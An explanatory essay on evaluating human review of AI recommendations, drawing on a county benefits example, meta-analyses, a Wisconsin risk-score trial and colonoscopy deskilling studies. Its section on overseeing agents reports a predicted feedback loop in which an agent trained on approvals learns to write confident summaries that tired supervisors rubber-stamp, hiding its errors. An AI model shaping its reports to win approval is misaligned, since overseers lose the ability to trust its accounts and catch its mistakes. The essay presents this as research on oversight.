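Suppose the model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 of them are wrong (the numbers are invented). Caseworkers override 90 recommendations, correcting 40 errors but also reversing 50 recommendations that were right. The model alone would have been right 900 times, and with review the county is right 890 times, so review has lowered accuracy from 90% to 89%.

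The county then redesigns the review. On the next 1,000 claims, the model again gets 100 wrong. Caseworkers override 80 recommendations, correcting 60 errors and reversing 20 right answers, and accuracy rises to 94%.

| | First design | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 9% | 8% |
| Errors corrected | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Right answers reversed | 50 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Overrides that were right | 44% | 75% |
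| Accuracy with review | 89% | 94% |

A manager who watched only the override rate would have seen almost no change, and might even have worried that staff were becoming too passive. If $c$ is the number of errors corrected, $r$ the number of right answers reversed and $N$ the number of claims, then

$$\text{override rate}=\frac{c+r}{N}\qquad\text{change in accuracy}=\frac{c-r}{N}$$

The override rate depends on the sum of the two numbers, and the change in accuracy depends on their difference, so the county can't calculate either one from the other.

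Suppose that caseworkers without the model decide 86% of claims correctly. The first design did better than the caseworkers alone but worse than the model alone. The redesigned review did better than both.

The county should also check whether these results could be luck. If each override were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 50 would occur about a third of the time. The first result therefore shows no sign of a benefit, but it doesn't prove that review did harm. A split of 60 to 20 is far too uneven to be luck. But the claims or the staff may have changed between the two periods, so it would be safer to run both designs in the same months and assign claims to them at random.

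### What hundreds of experiments found

Research often finds results like the county's first one, where people using the model did better than people alone but worse than the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that would be a gain of 6.4 points and a loss of 2.3.

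Much depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. One group of researchers found both patterns with the same kind of interface. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

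The overall loss is less certain than the gain. Comparing the combination with the better of the two is slightly unfair when they are close, because the better result in a small experiment has often come from luck. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, also notes that the analysis found no overall effect when looking only at studies from 2022–23.

In *AutoAnalysis*, an October 2026 update covering generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to search for papers and extract the results, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. But in the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, this time by 0.35. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger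 gains over people alone, although they had made no significant difference in the earlier analysis. These patterns are exploratory, and the agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage.

The update left out simple predictive models, so it probably excludes models like the county's. The 2024 analysis is closer to the county's situation, since a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems it covered. But it did not separate out experiments in which people had facts that the AI lacked, and having such facts is the main reason to expect a caseworker to improve on the model.

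### Planting errors in the queue

The county needs to know which recommendations were wrong to calculate its own figures, and for live claims it usually doesn't know. It can use seeded cases instead. Staff take closed files in which an independent assessor has established the right answer, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them in with the day's work.

Suppose caseworkers catch 20 errors out of 50, or 40%. The 95% interval around that figure is

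$$0.40\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40\times0.60}{50}}$$

or roughly 26% to 54%. The county has learned that its caseworkers miss many errors, but they might miss nearly half or nearly three-quarters. With 200 seeded cases and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to between 33% and 47%. At 19 minutes per claim, 50 cases take about 16 hours of staff time and 200 take about 63.

We can learn very little about individuals from these results. If each caseworker reviews five seeded cases, someone who normally catches 40% of errors will catch one or none about a third of the time.

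The queue also needs closed files with correct recommendations, because a caseworker who overrode everything would catch every planted error. The planted errors should be ones the model has made, since an absurd recommendation is too easy to spot. They should be about as rare as real errors, because staff who keep finding mistakes may become unusually alert. A closed file still can't test whether a caseworker would learn something from calling the claimant, unless a colleague plays the claimant.

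Seeding involves deceiving staff, and it can harm claimants if the county does it carelessly. A deliberately wrong recommendation should never go on a live claim, because a caseworker who missed the error would cut off someone's care. The software must also stop any decision on a seeded file before a letter goes out. Real claimants still wait slightly longer while caseworkers review the seeded files.

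In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planted errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that an organisation respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure rather than review well. For example, a caseworker who fears for her job has good reason to look for signs that a file contains a planted error instead of reading the claim.

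The county can reduce the deception by telling caseworkers in advance that the queue contains seeded cases and who will see the results. It can then reveal each seeded case soon after the decision, so the caseworker learns what she missed. Reporting results only for the whole team loses little information, because the individual figures are mostly noise.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

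Testing review against what later happens to real claimants, instead of against seeded cases, runs into the selective labels problem, because the county's own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. An override that wrongly continues care will probably never show up as a mistake.

Courts face the same problem. A court can see whether someone it released was arrested again, but not whether someone it kept in jail would have been. One way to fill the gap is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same records. In *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that this can fail because judges also jail people based on facts outside the records, so the two groups may differ in ways the records don't show.

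Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work the review describes, used a court's random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release more people than others, and how those extra people behave indicates how the people jailed by stricter judges might have behaved if released. This method can't cover people whom even the most lenient judge would jail, so the researchers had to try different assumptions about them.

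Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, offer another solution for organisations that can decide at random whether the person sees the recommendation. A judge can mistakenly release someone who then commits a crime, or demand bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. The court can count only the first kind of mistake. Suppose a share $h$ of all the people arrested would stay out of trouble if released, and a share $g$ are released and do stay out of trouble. The judge then demands bail unnecessarily from a share $h-g$.

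Nobody knows $h$, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. If $g_1$ is the share with the recommendation and $g_0$ the share without it, the change in unnecessary bail is

$$(h-g_1)-(h-g_0)=g_0-g_1$$

The unknown term cancels out, so the researchers can tell whether the recommendation changes the number of mistakes the judge makes, even though they can't tell what that number is. The method works only if the recommendation affects people solely through the judge's decision. If the judge told someone that a computer had predicted they would reoffend, hearing this might change the person's behaviour directly.

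The county could do the same by showing the score for a random half of its claims. It would have to find out what happened to everyone whose care it stopped, but it wouldn't need to guess about the rest.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Researchers used this design in Dane County, Wisconsin, in the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in a real court. At a first hearing, a judge decides whether to release someone on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or to require cash bail. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

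Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how the trial worked. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard about the person's job, family and time in the area. The first year of the trial supplied 1,891 cases:

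| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. Following the score's recommendation in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, largely because the recommendation was bail for too many people who would not have offended. Decisions by a large language model would also have been worse than the judge's.

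This is a null result, but it doesn't rule out a useful effect. Applying the method above to the counts in the table gives just under two percentage points fewer mistakes with the score, with a 95% interval from about 9 points fewer to about 5 points more. A change of a few points in either direction would matter a great deal to the people arrested, but this sample was too small to detect it. The results also cover only the first 12 months of a trial that ran for about 30 months.

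The trial also doesn't show that judges always do better than algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated that a more sophisticated algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Those figures come from a simulation with different data, so we can't tell from them how such an algorithm would do in Dane County.

### Why judges may rely on AI less than radiologists do

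Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely too much on algorithms. Judges often override them, and the Wisconsin score had little effect. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that a risk score's influence on sentencing shrank over time.

The review states that judges who saw the Wisconsin score followed it 70% of the time, but the trial's own table gives 75.5%. The judge also agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of the cases where it wasn't shown. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, so the difference of 5.6 percentage points is a better measure of reliance. Showing the recommendation reduced disagreement from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, a drop of nearly a fifth.

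The effects are much larger in laboratory studies. In Dratsch's mammography study, radiologists did far worse after wrong suggestions than after right ones. Sánchez describes a smaller study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Apparently the readers took the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer.

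Such errors were more common in both experiments than they are in practice. In the mammography study, suggestions were wrong far more often than in clinical use, and the screening study deliberately included many difficult cases. No patient's treatment depended on the answers. The studies show that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how many patients it harms.

The judge also had better grounds for disagreeing. A police officer's account or news of a steady job is evidence from outside the score, while a radiologist with only an image can only compare readings of that image. The recommendation was often too harsh, which would give an experienced judge reason to discount it. If outside evidence explains the difference, the county's caseworkers will resemble the judge only when they have something like the nurse's letter. The court trial measured averages, so it can't rule out serious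 over-reliance in a small number of cases.

Frequent overrides aren't reassuring in themselves. Stevenson and Doleac found that race predicted when judges departed from the Virginia tool, with longer sentences for Black defendants. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. Both these judges and those who did worse used information from outside the algorithm. The better judges picked facts that mattered, and were less likely to release people when the case involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

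### Colonoscopy before and after AI

All of these comparisons measure review at a single point in time. A review process that works in its first month could still fail later if caseworkers lose the ability to judge claims without the score. Most of the direct evidence on this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, because hospitals routinely record how often each doctor finds an adenoma.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without software assistance, before and after four Polish centres introduced software to mark possible growths. Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the introduction, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and a drop remained after the researchers adjusted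 for the differences they had measured.

But the study was observational, and Sánchez points out that seasonal changes, other trends or a different mix of patients could also explain the fall. Once a clinic has the software, for example, staff might use it for the patients most likely to have adenomas. Doctors would then find fewer adenomas in unaided procedures, even if they were as skilled as before. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss of skill would last.

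The main follow-up found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies: first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
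|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better.

For the experienced group, the raw figures are consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3, so the study would probably have detected a drop as large as the one in Poland, but not a smaller one. The evidence about the less experienced group is weaker because three of its doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The group had also gained many months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The researchers counted only larger polyps, so they could have missed a decline in finding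 small ones.

Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when they worked without it for others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Perhaps doctors look less carefully when they expect a prompt, and look carefully again once the prompts are gone. The Norwegian software also made no difference to experienced doctors while they were using it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

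Two other studies are more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues (2026), whose results Pedersen and colleagues summarise, followed doctors for three years after the software arrived and found that unaided detection rates did not decline. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few did not change significantly. As in Norway, ordinary practice over three years could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally. The AI-trained group later did better on quality measures, but the study included only six doctors.

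This evidence justifies monitoring unaided skill but doesn't establish that AI erodes it. The evidence also comes from one medical task, and a caseworker's skill in weighing letters and interviews might fade faster or more slowly.

### Overseeing AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues think the danger is greater with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Because the agent does the work, the person supervising it gets less practice. The agent also produces plans, logs and requests for approval faster than anyone can read them carefully. The supervisor starts approving out of habit, understands less of what is happening, and is poorly prepared when something goes wrong.

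In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to take over as the system becomes more capable. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve quickly. Its errors would then become harder to notice while the supervisor was getting worse at spotting them.

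They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act, and the person has to keep track of a plan that is already under way. This is a good reason to think that agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that supervising them causes a lasting loss of skill. The feedback loop is a prediction, and the evidence they give for lasting skill loss comes largely from research into other uses of AI, people's accounts of their own work, and early evidence such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

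Still, the colonoscopy results may understate the risk with agents. A doctor who uses detection software guides the instrument and watches the screen, and so practises most of the task every day. Someone who supervises an agent may only read its account of what it did. The home-care caseworker is in between. She uses more of her skill if she reads the file and answers the rule's questions than if she only approves a score.

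### Keeping the skill

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, breaks and retraining, but they don't test these remedies in their paper. Evidence for each has to come from other sources, and there is little of it.

Feedback on outcomes has the most experimental support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that ordinary people predicted reoffending fairly well in an experiment where they learned the right answer after each case. In experiments without immediate feedback, people were considerably less accurate. The tasks were short and the participants had no experience of the work, so the results show that feedback helps people learn to predict but don't show whether it preserves an expert's skill. Feedback in real work is also slower and incomplete. If caseworkers hear only about people who came to harm after losing care, they may learn to continue care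 for everyone.

It is unclear whether regular unaided sessions preserve skill, because no study here compared people who had them with similar people who had none. The Polish doctors performed an average of 34 colonoscopies each without the software in the three months after it arrived, and their detection rate still fell. If that fall was a loss of skill, mixing aided and unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Okumura's doctors also worked both with and without aid, but showed no decline.

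Rotation has the weakest support as a way to keep a skill. Moving a caseworker to another task may relieve boredom and fatigue, but it gives her no practice at judging home-care claims, and claimants may lose someone who knows their history. Alternating between claims with and without the score would give her practice, but the claims without the score are then unaided sessions, and the evidence for those has the same gap.

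Unaided sessions can also show whether skill is declining. The county already has a low-effort version of these sessions, because its caseworkers record an answer before they see the score. The first answers of doctors who worked with a failing heart-sound AI stayed about as accurate as before, but this was over 40 recordings, not months. An independent assessor could check a random sample of the caseworkers' first answers each quarter. Random sampling would avoid one weakness of the Polish study, where the patients left for unaided procedures may have differed from the rest.

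The county would need about 600 first answers from each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 86% to 80%. A small office might have to combine several quarters. Some caseworkers may put less effort into a first answer when they know a score is coming, so the county should occasionally tell them that no score will appear. A colleague could compare each answer from those sessions with the score before the decision takes effect, to protect the claimants.

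The same assessments can supply the feedback. Because the assessor visits a random sample of claimants, caseworkers would learn about care they wrongly continued as well as care they wrongly stopped. If their first answers get worse while their final decisions stay accurate, the model is making up for the lost skill. The county should then restore unaided practice before it has to manage without the model.
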